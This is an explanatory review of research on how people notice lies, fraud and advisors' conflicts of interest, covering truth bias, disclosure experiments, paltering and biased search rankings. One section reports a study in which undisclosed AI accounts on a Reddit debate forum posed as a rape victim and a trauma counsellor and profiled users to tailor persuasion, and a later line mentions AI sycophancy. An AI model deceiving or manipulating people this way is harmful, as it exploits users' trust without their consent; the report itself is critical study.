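In *ALIED*, Street (2015) proposes an "adaptive lie detector" account, in which people judge a statement by evidence that bears directly on it, such as a confession or the amount of detail. When that evidence is weak, they rely on what they know about the situation, such as that friends are mostly honest or that salespeople often lie. On this account, people have no default judgment. They usually believe others because cues to lying are poor and most speakers tell the truth, and the same reasoning should make them lean towards disbelief when they are among liars.

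Street supports this with several findings. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to judge statements as lies. Truth bias shrinks when judges may answer "unsure", which suggests that some of their "honest" verdicts are guesses. People also use very good evidence when they have it. In an experiment where a speaker's incentive perfectly predicted whether they would lie or tell the truth, judges who learned the incentive were almost always right. But adding the speaker's behaviour lowered their accuracy to just under 80%, so people do not always rely on the best evidence they have.

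The two accounts make opposite predictions about people who expect lies. Street predicts that they will lean towards disbelief. Levine predicts that their truth bias will weaken but persist, and says that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data. Street concedes that making people suspicious sometimes only reduces truth bias. If a warning did reverse the bias, swapping the laboratory judge's accuracy figures to 47% for truths and 61% for lies, her overall accuracy would rise as lies became more common, from 48% when nine statements in ten are true to 60% when only one is. Experiments that varied the share of lies cannot distinguish the two accounts unless they also changed what participants expected, because a participant who expects honesty should lean towards belief on either account.

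Levine holds that belief is passive and doubt takes mental effort. But Street cites experiments in which people disbelieved as quickly as they believed, and one in which suspicious people judged about as many statements to be lies when distracted by a task as when not. These results count against a strong version of the default. The participants, however, already had to judge whether statements were true, and Levine's central claim is about people who have not thought to ask. He could also class any expectation of lies as a trigger. Street complains that anything that produces disbelief can be added to the list of triggers, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

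Bertram and colleagues' experiments pose a problem for Street's view. The researchers measured how trusting 679 people were and how many people these participants expected to lie in a given interaction. In a later session, the participants judged statements chosen because it was hard to tell whether they were true. Some were bare factual claims, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". In the second study, the claims appeared to come from earlier participants who might be lying to them. In the third, participants acted as jurors and judged ten witness statements.

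Street's account suggests that people should have relied on their beliefs about honesty, because the statements contained so little evidence. But people who expected more lies were no less likely to believe a statement, and a general readiness to trust did not predict belief in any of the three studies. In the third study, even people's estimates of how many witnesses lie in court made no detectable difference.

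These results weaken the common-sense idea that suspicious people judge claims more sceptically. They are weaker evidence against the adaptive account than they seem, because a single question about lying in everyday life may not capture what someone assumes when judging a claim about body temperature. An earlier study by Levine and colleagues found that more trusting people did show more truth bias, though they were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

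### Trust in a particular person

A person's history with the speaker may matter more than their general outlook. Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed in 1986 that as couples grow closer, each partner becomes more confident that they can tell when the other is lying. This confidence, they argued, makes partners more inclined to believe each other, a tendency called truth bias, and so worse at catching lies. Their research on dating couples supported this account.

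McCornack and Levine then warned people that their partner might lie. Levine recalls that this reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it, even among those made most suspicious. A long-standing client of a broker might likewise grow more confident in their own judgment of the broker with every satisfactory meeting, and so more inclined to believe the broker. The studies did not test this, and love gives partners reasons to believe each other that clients don't have.

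Familiarity can also expose a lie, because someone who knows a person well can notice when a message is out of character. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud in 2020, including "friend in need" fraud, in which a stranger poses as a relative or friend and asks for money. Among respondents who had resisted this fraud, 47% relied on personal knowledge. One explained, "My father would never do that". Targets can also check by calling the real relative or friend.

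### What alerted people to fraud

Across all types of fraud, 934 people described a failed attempt in their own words. The researchers coded 69% as having recognised it through knowledge of fraud, such as knowing that banks do not request details by text message. Some 28% spotted a factual mistake, such as a bill for something they had never ordered, and 26% reported a vague feeling that something was wrong (people could give more than one reason). Only 4% looked for further information and 5.5% contacted other people, because most recognised the fraud immediately and had no need to.

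The 69% figure is partly circular, because it includes people who wrote only that the message was clearly phishing. Still, the answers fit Levine's triggers fairly well. People noticed a conflict with something they already knew, or remembered a warning from the news.

The victims had seen much less. Of the 393 who answered, 78% had noticed nothing to suggest fraud, either at the time or in hindsight. A quarter of the 222 victims who explained how the fraud could have been prevented mentioned seeking more information, but people who suspect nothing have no reason to seek it.

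Junger and colleagues conclude that fraud knowledge is the best protection. Of the people who mentioned knowledge when describing a failed attempt, 15.3% had fallen for a fraud that year, compared with 35.6% of those who did not mention it. Of the people who checked information, 27.0% had been victims, compared with 16.9% of those who did not check. These figures link how someone resisted one attempt to whether they fell for any fraud in the same year, so they do not show that checking is harmful. People who check may find frauds harder to recognise or meet more convincing ones.

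Investment fraud comes closest to bad advice, and knowledge helped fewer people with it than with phishing. Knowledge figured in 49% of accounts of investment fraud, compared with 84% for phishing, while vague distrust figured in 44%, compared with 23%. A promise of future profit is hard to check against anything the target knows. Honest-looking advice with a hidden slant should be even harder to check, because it need not resemble any fraud that people have heard about. The survey could not capture such cases, since people who never discover that an advisor has steered them will not report being victims or near victims.

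### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

A field experiment shows that people may voice little suspicion when they do not know they are being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model had written them. Some claimed a personal history that gave their arguments weight. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a model guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the argument.

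Forum users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, and the AI accounts collected more than 100. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, after it had ended.

The users' silence is weaker evidence than it seems that they suspected nothing. The forum's rules forbid users to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, so anyone with doubts had a reason not to post them. Reddit later said that it had detected many of the fake accounts itself, though a platform can use technical evidence that ordinary readers never see. The experiment also did not test whether users noticed that someone was trying to persuade them, which was the declared purpose of every reply on the forum. They apparently failed to notice who was doing it. Users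 of a forum that invites argument have an innocent explanation for a stranger's attempts to persuade them, and an invented life story gives the stranger an apparent reason to care about the topic.

The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, asking it to prevent publication. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content. The researchers replied that a realistic test required users to be unaware of it, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The university's ethics commission issued the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit's chief legal officer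 called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish.

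## Do people notice when a human advisor's interests conflict with theirs?

An advisor has a conflict of interest when personal gain could lead them to neglect their duty to a client, as when a broker earns a commission on one fund but not another. Laboratory studies of such advice mostly measure how closely clients follow it, and seldom whether they noticed anything wrong. A client can follow advice less closely without suspecting the advisor.

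### How much people discount advice

Most of this research uses the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", makes a numerical estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and may then revise their own. Researchers calculate the weight of advice from these three figures:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a judge guesses that a jar of coins holds $15, hears $25 from an advisor and settles on $19, the weight is (19 − 15) ÷ (25 − 15), or 0.4.

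If two people are about equally good at guessing and make independent errors, averaging their guesses is sensible, which means giving the other person's guess a weight of about 0.5. People usually give advice less weight than that, with an average of 0.39 across 129 datasets and 17,296 participants. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the advisor's.

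The average can hide very different behaviour. If 61 of 100 judges ignored the advice and the other 39 adopted it completely, the average weight would also be 0.39, even though nobody moved 39% of the way. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues therefore examine the strategies behind the average.

Discounting advice may be a reasonable habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of Jaquiery's 2021 thesis, points out that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but that too much trust can be very harmful in the rest of their lives. Because people who discount everyone's advice also discount honest advisors, the habit is not evidence that they detect a conflict of interest. People do adjust somewhat to what they are told about an advisor. The average weight they gave to advice was 0.48 when the description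 suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice, and the last two did not differ reliably.

A general discount also gives little protection against an advisor who expects it. The judge in the example moves from $15 to $19 when she hears $25. If the advisor says $35 instead and she gives it the same weight, she moves to $23. To protect herself, she would have to recognise which advisor was exaggerating and by how much.

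### The jar of coins

Regulators often try to help by making advisors disclose their conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether this works. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, reports the experiment in full.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one an advisor or an estimator. Advisors examined six jars of coins closely, knowing that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and made their own estimate. They could earn up to $5 for being accurate.

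In one group, advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 above the true value. Only one of these two groups had a note in large bold type under each suggestion, saying that the advisor's pay depended on how high the estimate was. Advisors also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisors suggested with what they believed.

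| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

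Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse. Advisors with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $7 more. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the advice was about $4 higher. Their errors were about $1.50 larger, which was significant. They earned less and their advisors earned more, but both differences fell just short of significance.

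The coin task was flawed because nearly everyone underestimated the value of the jars, which averaged $18.16. Inflated advice therefore sometimes brought people closer to the true value, and a sensible estimator who discounted it could end up further away. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were further off.

Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators had a photograph, a map and details of each house. They kept the same advisor for all four, and advisors with a conflict to disclose had to write the disclosure by hand.

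Honest advisors suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,000. This time, disclosure clearly led estimators to discount the advice more, by about $26,000 rather than about $11,000. Their estimates were still higher, at $230,000 with disclosure, compared with $221,000 without it and about $203,000 with honest advice. The difference between the two conflict groups' estimates could be due to chance. The difference in earnings was clearer, as estimators earned $0.87 per house when they knew about the conflict and $1.37 when they did not.

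The estimators who didn't know about the conflict also discounted inflated advice, whereas those with honest advisors barely discounted. The uninformed estimators had evidently noticed that the figures looked high. But noticing a high figure is not the same as detecting manipulation, since an honest advisor can also be wrong. More than half of the exaggeration still ended up in their estimates.

There are two likely reasons the advisors exaggerated more after disclosure. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised their figures to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

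People making estimates had trouble ignoring a number once they had seen it. In an experiment with 112 students, Cain and Moore suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low to questions such as the size of the US population. They warned some students that the source of the suggestion wanted an artificially high answer, and others that the source wanted a low one. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. People who know that an advisor wants a high answer still don't know what they would have answered without his suggestion.

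### Following advice one distrusts

A client who realizes that advice is bad may still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) asked members of the public in Pittsburgh to choose between two lotteries, each decided by a die roll. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Participants received a written recommendation from a stranger, who then watched them choose. They also had the full list of prizes, so they did not depend on the stranger for information.

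In one experiment, people chose between two lotteries after hearing from an advisor. When the advisor had nothing at stake, only 7% took the worse lottery. Other advisors could win a prize only if the person they advised took the worse lottery, and most of them recommended it. Among the people they advised, 42% took it when the advisor didn't disclose this incentive, and 76% took it when the advisor did.

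Disclosure lowered trust, as intended. Among choosers whose advisor recommended the worse lottery, agreement that the advisor had put their interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. However, choosers' average discomfort about turning the recommendation down rose from 2.57 to 3.14. Sah and colleagues compare the situation to meeting a beggar. Once both people know what the advisor stands to gain, "I earn money if you choose B" sounds like a request to choose B.

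The prizes were small, such as chocolate bars and gift cards, so people lost little by giving in. A second experiment with prizes worth more than twice as much produced an even larger effect, from 30% to 75%. The stakes were still far lower than in a decision about surgery or a pension, where people might be more willing to disappoint an advisor.

In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah and colleagues identify another source of pressure. After an advisor discloses a conflict of interest, people worry that rejecting the advice could look like an accusation of bias. This worry arises whether the disclosure is voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict is large or small.

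These results show detection separately from compliance, while most of the coin and house measurements combine the two. If the researchers had recorded only people's choices, they would have concluded that disclosure made people more trusting.

### When disclosure helps

People feel less pressure to follow advice when the disclosure doesn't come from the advisor in person. In a third lottery experiment by Sah and colleagues, some advisors disclosed their incentive in person, while other choosers read about it in a private note in their instructions. After a personal disclosure, 75% of choosers picked the worse lottery, compared with 53% after a note. Every chooser was told of the conflict, so the experiment does not show that a note is better than no disclosure. The pressure also fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A "Sponsored" label on an AI system's recommendation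 is closer to the note, because the user has no human advisor to disappoint.

People can also discount advice more accurately if they have something to compare it with. Cain and colleagues found that placing biased advice directly beside unbiased advice helped correct insufficient discounting. The client can get an idea of the size of the bias from the difference between the two figures, but not from a statement about the advisor's pay. However, people rarely seek a second opinion, partly because it takes time and money and partly because they don't want to insult their first advisor.

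Experience may also help people adjust for a disclosed conflict. Cain expects disclosure to help institutional investors and experienced lawyers more than patients or home buyers, because the investors and lawyers have some idea of how far a given conflict distorts advice. Other experiments suggest that disclosure may be useful when the advisor has little advantage in expertise and harmful when the advantage is large, which is when people most need advice.

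Reputation could restrain advisors whether or not they disclose anything. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) used the jars of coins again, with advisors who had reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. But competition can reward honesty only if clients eventually find out which advisors were honest.

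Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more favourable experiments, arguing that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, in which case there is no lie for her patient to detect. Many patients accept that gifts and payments influence doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected.

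### Services that clients cannot judge

Economists call services credence goods when customers cannot judge their quality even after buying them. If a mechanic replaces a working part, the car runs well afterward, just as it would if the part had been faulty. Researchers have therefore sent trained people who already know what service is needed to pose as ordinary customers.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent auditors posing as clients to financial advisers. Some of the auditors' portfolios contained mistakes that an adviser could profit from encouraging, and others did not. Advisers tended to encourage clients who were chasing recent high returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. A real client who was chasing returns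 would have heard a professional endorse her own ideas, which would have given her little reason to be suspicious.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment. Some of them may have been mistaken or overcautious, so this figure doesn't show how often dentists deliberately deceive patients. An unnecessary recommendation would look the same to the patient whether it was an honest error or a deception.

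Some sellers also consider who is likely to notice. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues had researchers pose as passengers in Athens taxis for *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013). Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and were about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill when the passenger seemed unfamiliar with local fares. A survey of passengers who know their way around would therefore overstate how often the targeted passengers notice.

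These studies measure how often experts give bad advice or overcharge, not how often customers detect it. They also explain why complaints are a poor guide to either rate. A taxi passenger can compare the route with a map afterwards, but home buyers, as Cain notes, seldom learn what the houses they rejected sold for, so they have little to check an agent's advice against.

### Learning an advisor's intentions from outcomes

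People have a better chance of noticing a conflict of interest when they deal with an advisor repeatedly and see how each piece of advice turned out. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, paired 32 volunteers as players and advisors. The player predicted which of two outcomes a lottery would produce and could see the odds on a pie chart. The advisor had better information and recommended one of the outcomes. The advisor's incentives could change during the game, so the advisor sometimes gained by helping the player and sometimes by misleading them.

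A simple learning model describes what a player might do. After each round, she updates her estimate of how likely the adviser is to be helpful:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate is the share of the gap between the outcome and her current trust that she closes after each recommendation. If she trusts the adviser 90% and has a learning rate of 0.2, one wrong recommendation lowers her trust to 72%, a second to 58% and a third to 46%. He can therefore mislead her three times before she thinks he is more likely to mislead her than to help.

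A higher learning rate would protect her sooner, but it would also make her abandon honest advisers after a little bad luck. The hierarchical models in the title deal with this trade-off by adding levels. The player estimates whether the present advice is correct, how inclined the adviser is to help, and how quickly that inclination is changing. If the adviser seems changeable, she gives recent results more weight. If he has been steady for a long time, she treats an occasional wrong answer as an accident.

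Researchers have since turned the game into a standard test. In the version used in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (2024), participants go through 153 rounds, watching recorded recommendations from an adviser who is consistently helpful at first and then changes intentions rapidly. The researchers tell them beforehand that wrong advice could be an honest mistake or reflect an incentive to mislead.

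These conditions make a conflict of interest far easier to detect than it is in ordinary life. Participants know the adviser may turn against them, and they get quick, clear results dozens of times. Someone who buys a pension or has a tooth filled may make that decision only a few times, and a bad fund can do well for years by luck. A little feedback may not be enough. In the house experiment, Cain announced the true price of the previous house before each of the last two rounds, but this did not noticeably reduce the harm from biased advice.

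### Judging advisors when outcomes stay hidden

Without results to go on, people can still ask whether an advisor agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why this is often reasonable. If two people each answer a two-way question and make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

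A client who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and with one who is right 60% of the time in 54% of cases. The two advisors differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8 points in how often the client agrees with them.

When a client is sure of her answer, an advisor who disagrees is probably wrong, and she should trust him much less. His disagreement is much weaker evidence against him if she was only guessing.

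Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. Overall, participants rated the accurate advisors as more competent, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. But within the group without feedback, the difference fell just short of significance, so the evidence that they could tell the advisors apart is suggestive at best.

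The method fails when the advisor's errors are not independent of the client's. An advisor who repeated the client's opinion would always agree with her and so look infallible, although he would be right only as often as she was. Pescetelli and Yeung tested correlated opinions in two further experiments and found that they distorted whom people trusted, as predicted. Shared news sources or prejudices can create such correlations by accident, but a manipulative advisor can also create them deliberately by agreeing with the client on everything except the decision he is paid to influence. Sycophancy in AI systems has a similar effect, even when nobody plans it.

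According to *Trust is a two way street* (2025), people also take an advisor's confidence as a sign of accuracy, even though the two are at best weakly related, and even when advisors exaggerate their confidence to be more persuasive. Dishonest advisors can easily fake confidence, just as they can fake agreement.

In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) looked at whether people can recognise a biased advisor without seeing outcomes. A guesser had to say whether a hidden pot was "blue" or "red", meaning that three of its five balls were that colour. In each round, an advisor drew three balls, putting each one back, and sent the guesser a one-word hint. Some advisors earned more when the guess was correct, while others earned more whenever the guesser chose a particular colour. Guessers knew the odds of getting a biased advisor, but they didn't learn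 the advisor's type or the pot's colour until the end.

When guessers had only the hints to go on, they followed about 78% of hints from unbiased human advisors and 67% of hints from biased ones. This suggests a modest ability to detect bias, but guessers' stated beliefs offer little support for it. When asked at the end how likely their advisor was to be unbiased, guessers with biased advisors gave answers only about 3.5 percentage points lower than those with unbiased advisors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

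The guessers relied instead on how often the advisor changed the hint. Each change made them think the advisor was slightly more likely to be unbiased, which makes sense because an advisor who always wants "blue" has no reason to say "red". But biased advisors changed their hints an average of 2.9 times in ten rounds, compared with 3.7 for unbiased ones, so the number of changes was a poor way to tell them apart. Guessers also became less likely to follow a hint after a change, apparently because it suggested that the advisor did not know the answer. An honest advisor could therefore lose influence by repeating a hint, which made her seem more biased, or by changing it, which made her seem less informed.

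Some guessers could draw one ball of their own each round, and they followed fewer of the wrong hints. A single ball matches the pot's colour only 60% of the time, but several balls together are more reliable. These guessers relied mainly on whether a hint agreed with all the balls they had seen so far. This is also judging by agreement, but it is much harder for an advisor to exploit because the balls came from the pot and the advisor never saw them.

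## What do people miss when nothing the advisor says is false?

A guesser who draws her own balls from the pot can catch an advisor's wrong hint. An advisor can also mislead by choosing which true things to say.

Suppose a client asks a broker, "Has this fund ever had a bad year?" He answers, "It's beaten the market three years running, and I have clients who've been in it since it opened." She asks what else she should look at, and he names two funds with worse records. Everything he tells her is true, but he doesn't mention that the fund lost a third of its value four years ago, that it charges twice the usual fee, or that he earns a commission on it.

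The broker dodged her question by answering a different one. He picked the three years that suited him and left out the loss, the fee and the commission. He also described his own fund first and at the greatest length, which made the other two look like afterthoughts.

Steven McCornack, who also studied truth bias in couples, explained replies like this in 1992 with information manipulation theory. He built on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people can hold a conversation only if they assume the other person is cooperating. Listeners expect a speaker to give enough information (quantity), say what is true (quality), stick to the point (relation) and be clear (manner). A speaker misleads by secretly breaking one of these expectations while the listener assumes he is keeping it. The client assumes the broker has fully answered her question, so she concludes there was no bad year. He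 has broken the expectations of quantity and relation, but checking his statements for truth tests only quality.

McCornack's theory grew out of a study he ran as a doctoral student, in which he described situations that usually provoke lies and asked students what they would say. He had planned to code the replies as true or false, but most of them mixed the two. In an earlier study, people recorded one of their own important conversations and analysed it afterwards, and 61.5% of the utterances were less than completely honest. In a 2014 revision of the theory, McCornack and colleagues argue that leaving out awkward information is the most common form of deception, and that listeners can hardly ever detect it unless they already know what is missing.

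Critics objected in 1996 that the theory classifies ways of misleading people without explaining how a listener draws a false conclusion from a true statement. McCornack himself later called it a useful framework rather than a real theory. The four expectations are still a convenient list of ways an answer can go wrong.

### Misleading with true statements

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define "paltering" as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from a lie of omission, in which the speaker only fails to correct a listener's mistake. In their example, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. The car has failed to start twice in the past year, but the seller could reply that it drives smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

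People can recognize paltering when they have all the facts. The researchers gave 100 Americans definitions of paltering, lying and omission, then asked them to classify descriptions of deceptive acts. Participants identified paltering about as well as the other two, and 73% got all three paltering questions right. A buyer has a harder task because she doesn't know about the two breakdowns.

The team tested how paltering works on someone who doesn't know the facts by having 80 students each negotiate the sale of a piece of land, face to face, with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial use. Sellers knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and their instructions prompted them to ask whether the buyer planned commercial development. Every buyer did plan it. Some admitted it,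 some lied, and some paltered with lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Trust in the buyer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.7 |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.1 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.8 |

Paltering, or giving true but misleading answers, misled sellers about as well as lying did. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, and the small differences could be due to chance, though trust ratings measure suspicion only indirectly. When sellers learned the buyer's real plan, trust fell by about two points among those who had heard a lie or a palter. They evidently regarded the palter as a deception once they could recognise it.

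People may also encounter this kind of deception more often than outright lies. In another experiment, participants imagined selling the car with the starting problem and chose between admitting the problem and misleading the buyer. The misleading message was chosen by 71% of participants when it was a palter and 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie gave them a better chance of a sale. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21% who said they lied.

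The survey of executives calls for some caution. Harvard later concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators state who collected the data for each study, three of the other four authors say she helped collect data only for the survey, and the fourth did not know. The land negotiation therefore doesn't appear to depend on her data.

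### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have argued that omission should not work on a rational listener. In a simple example, a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but cannot lie. The buyer then guesses the quality. The buyer earns more for a closer guess, while the seller earns more for a higher one.

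If every seller stayed silent about a product's quality, rated from 1 to 5, the buyer's best guess would be the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better by revealing it. Once they do, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, so the best guess drops to 2, and sellers with a 3 have a reason to speak. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 reveal it as well. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by speaking, so a rational buyer treats silence as proof of a 1. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, customers would need no disclosure laws, because companies would either publish their information or customers would assume the worst.

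In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play this game for 45 rounds, with a new random partner each round. In the group where players kept the same role and never learned the result of a round, senders revealed 97% of the 5s and 82% of the 3s, but only 42% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. The numbers they hid averaged 1.73, but receivers' guesses about them averaged 2.24.

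Receivers did draw some conclusion from silence, since they guessed well below 3. But they moved only about 60% of the way from 3 to the correct answer, which made it profitable for a sender to hide a 2. Receivers knew that hardly anyone reveals a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reveal 2s and 3s, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a middling one.

Receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings even when the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten for a final decision. Playing both roles did not help either, since many people who hid low numbers shrewdly as senders were naive about what silence meant when they were receivers.

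Feedback did help a third group, who learned after every round what the true number was and whether the sender had revealed it. In the last 15 rounds, their guesses about hidden numbers averaged 1.50 and the true average was 1.46, so the error almost disappeared. In the group with fixed roles and no feedback, guesses over the same rounds were still 0.59 too high. Guesses did not fall when the researchers showed players summary statistics on how often senders in their session had revealed each number.

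Jin and colleagues conclude that buyers may learn to distrust silence about whether a cereal is crunchy, which they discover when they eat it, but not about whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean. Most advice is more like the kitchen, because people can't easily find out later what they weren't told. The game also makes silence unusually easy to notice, because the receiver sees a blank where the number should be and knows that the sender chose to leave it. The broker's client sees no blank, because he told her about three good years instead, and she may not know that fees vary enough to be worth asking about.

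### Treating what one sees as all there is

Missing information can mislead people even when they know exactly how someone selected the rest. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants in Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if needed to bring the total to at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer comprehension questions about it before they could begin.

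In one task, people who first saw 150 and guessed "above" were then shown 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers stayed hidden. Under the rule, both had to be below 100, so a sensible estimate for each was 70:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

Someone who forgot about the hidden numbers and averaged the four visible ones would get 130. The median answer was 120 among people who had to remember the hidden numbers themselves, and 110 in a control group whose screen also displayed a 70 for each hidden number.

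That 120 comes mostly from averaging two kinds of people. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough to show a stable method, but 87% of those either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Very few corrected partially.

Enke then tested whether people were unable to make the correction or never thought of it. Nearly 80% could work out the average of numbers above or below 100 when asked directly, so the arithmetic was not too hard for most of them. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average error by about half. Harder sums made people more likely to forget the hidden numbers, even when working out what was hidden was no more difficult. The hidden numbers apparently did not come to mind, especially when people were busy with the visible ones, as a client is when working through a broker's charts.

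Feedback made no difference here, although it did in the silence game. But participants learned the true averages for only six practice tasks, whereas players in the silence game had 45 rounds. Participants who learn that they misestimated an average also can't tell from the error what caused it, while a receiver who guesses 3 and learns that the silent sender had a 1 can see what the silence meant.

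### Measured awareness in three settings

These experiments measure people's mistakes but not whether they suspected anything. Researchers have measured awareness more directly in studies of biased search results, advertising that resembles news, and choices that an experimenter secretly switched, using a different test of awareness in each.

Search rankings can mislead through order alone. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, in which rankings that favoured one candidate shifted undecided voters' preferences. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (Epstein, Newland and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several platforms. Its 536 American participants knew almost nothing about the two main candidates in Australia's 2019 election, and used imitations of Google, X and Alexa in random order. On the imitation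 of Google, everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, and only the ranking differed. For 365 participants, all three platforms favoured the same candidate.

The number voting for that candidate rose by 42% after the first platform and by 67% after all three. If half the group had supported him at the start, a 67% rise would bring his support to 83%. To measure awareness without a leading question, the researchers asked whether anything had "bothered" participants about the content. Only 20 of the 365, or 5.5%, gave answers that showed awareness of bias. The question comes close to measuring unprompted detection, but it misses anyone who noticed a slant and did not mind it.

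The 5.5% also reflects more than people's response to true information in a slanted order. The imitation of X showed an alert that one candidate had been caught spending taxpayers' money on a holiday in Mexico. The researchers named whichever candidate suited the group, so the story could not have been true of both men. Epstein and colleagues say awareness was far higher in earlier experiments that used only a biased search engine.

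The 20 people who noticed bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others. Epstein's team suggests that people trust a computer's output even when they can see that it is biased. But judging by the percentages, the favoured candidate's votes among these 20 people rose from 8 to 16, which is little data to base any explanation on. They may have read more carefully, and so noticed and absorbed more.

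The paper cites seven others as full or partial replications of the original finding, and Epstein is the first author of three of them. All the participants in the 2025 study were unusually easy to sway, since they had no prior opinion of either candidate and voted minutes after reading. The effect could be much smaller on voters who know the candidates or see competing sources.

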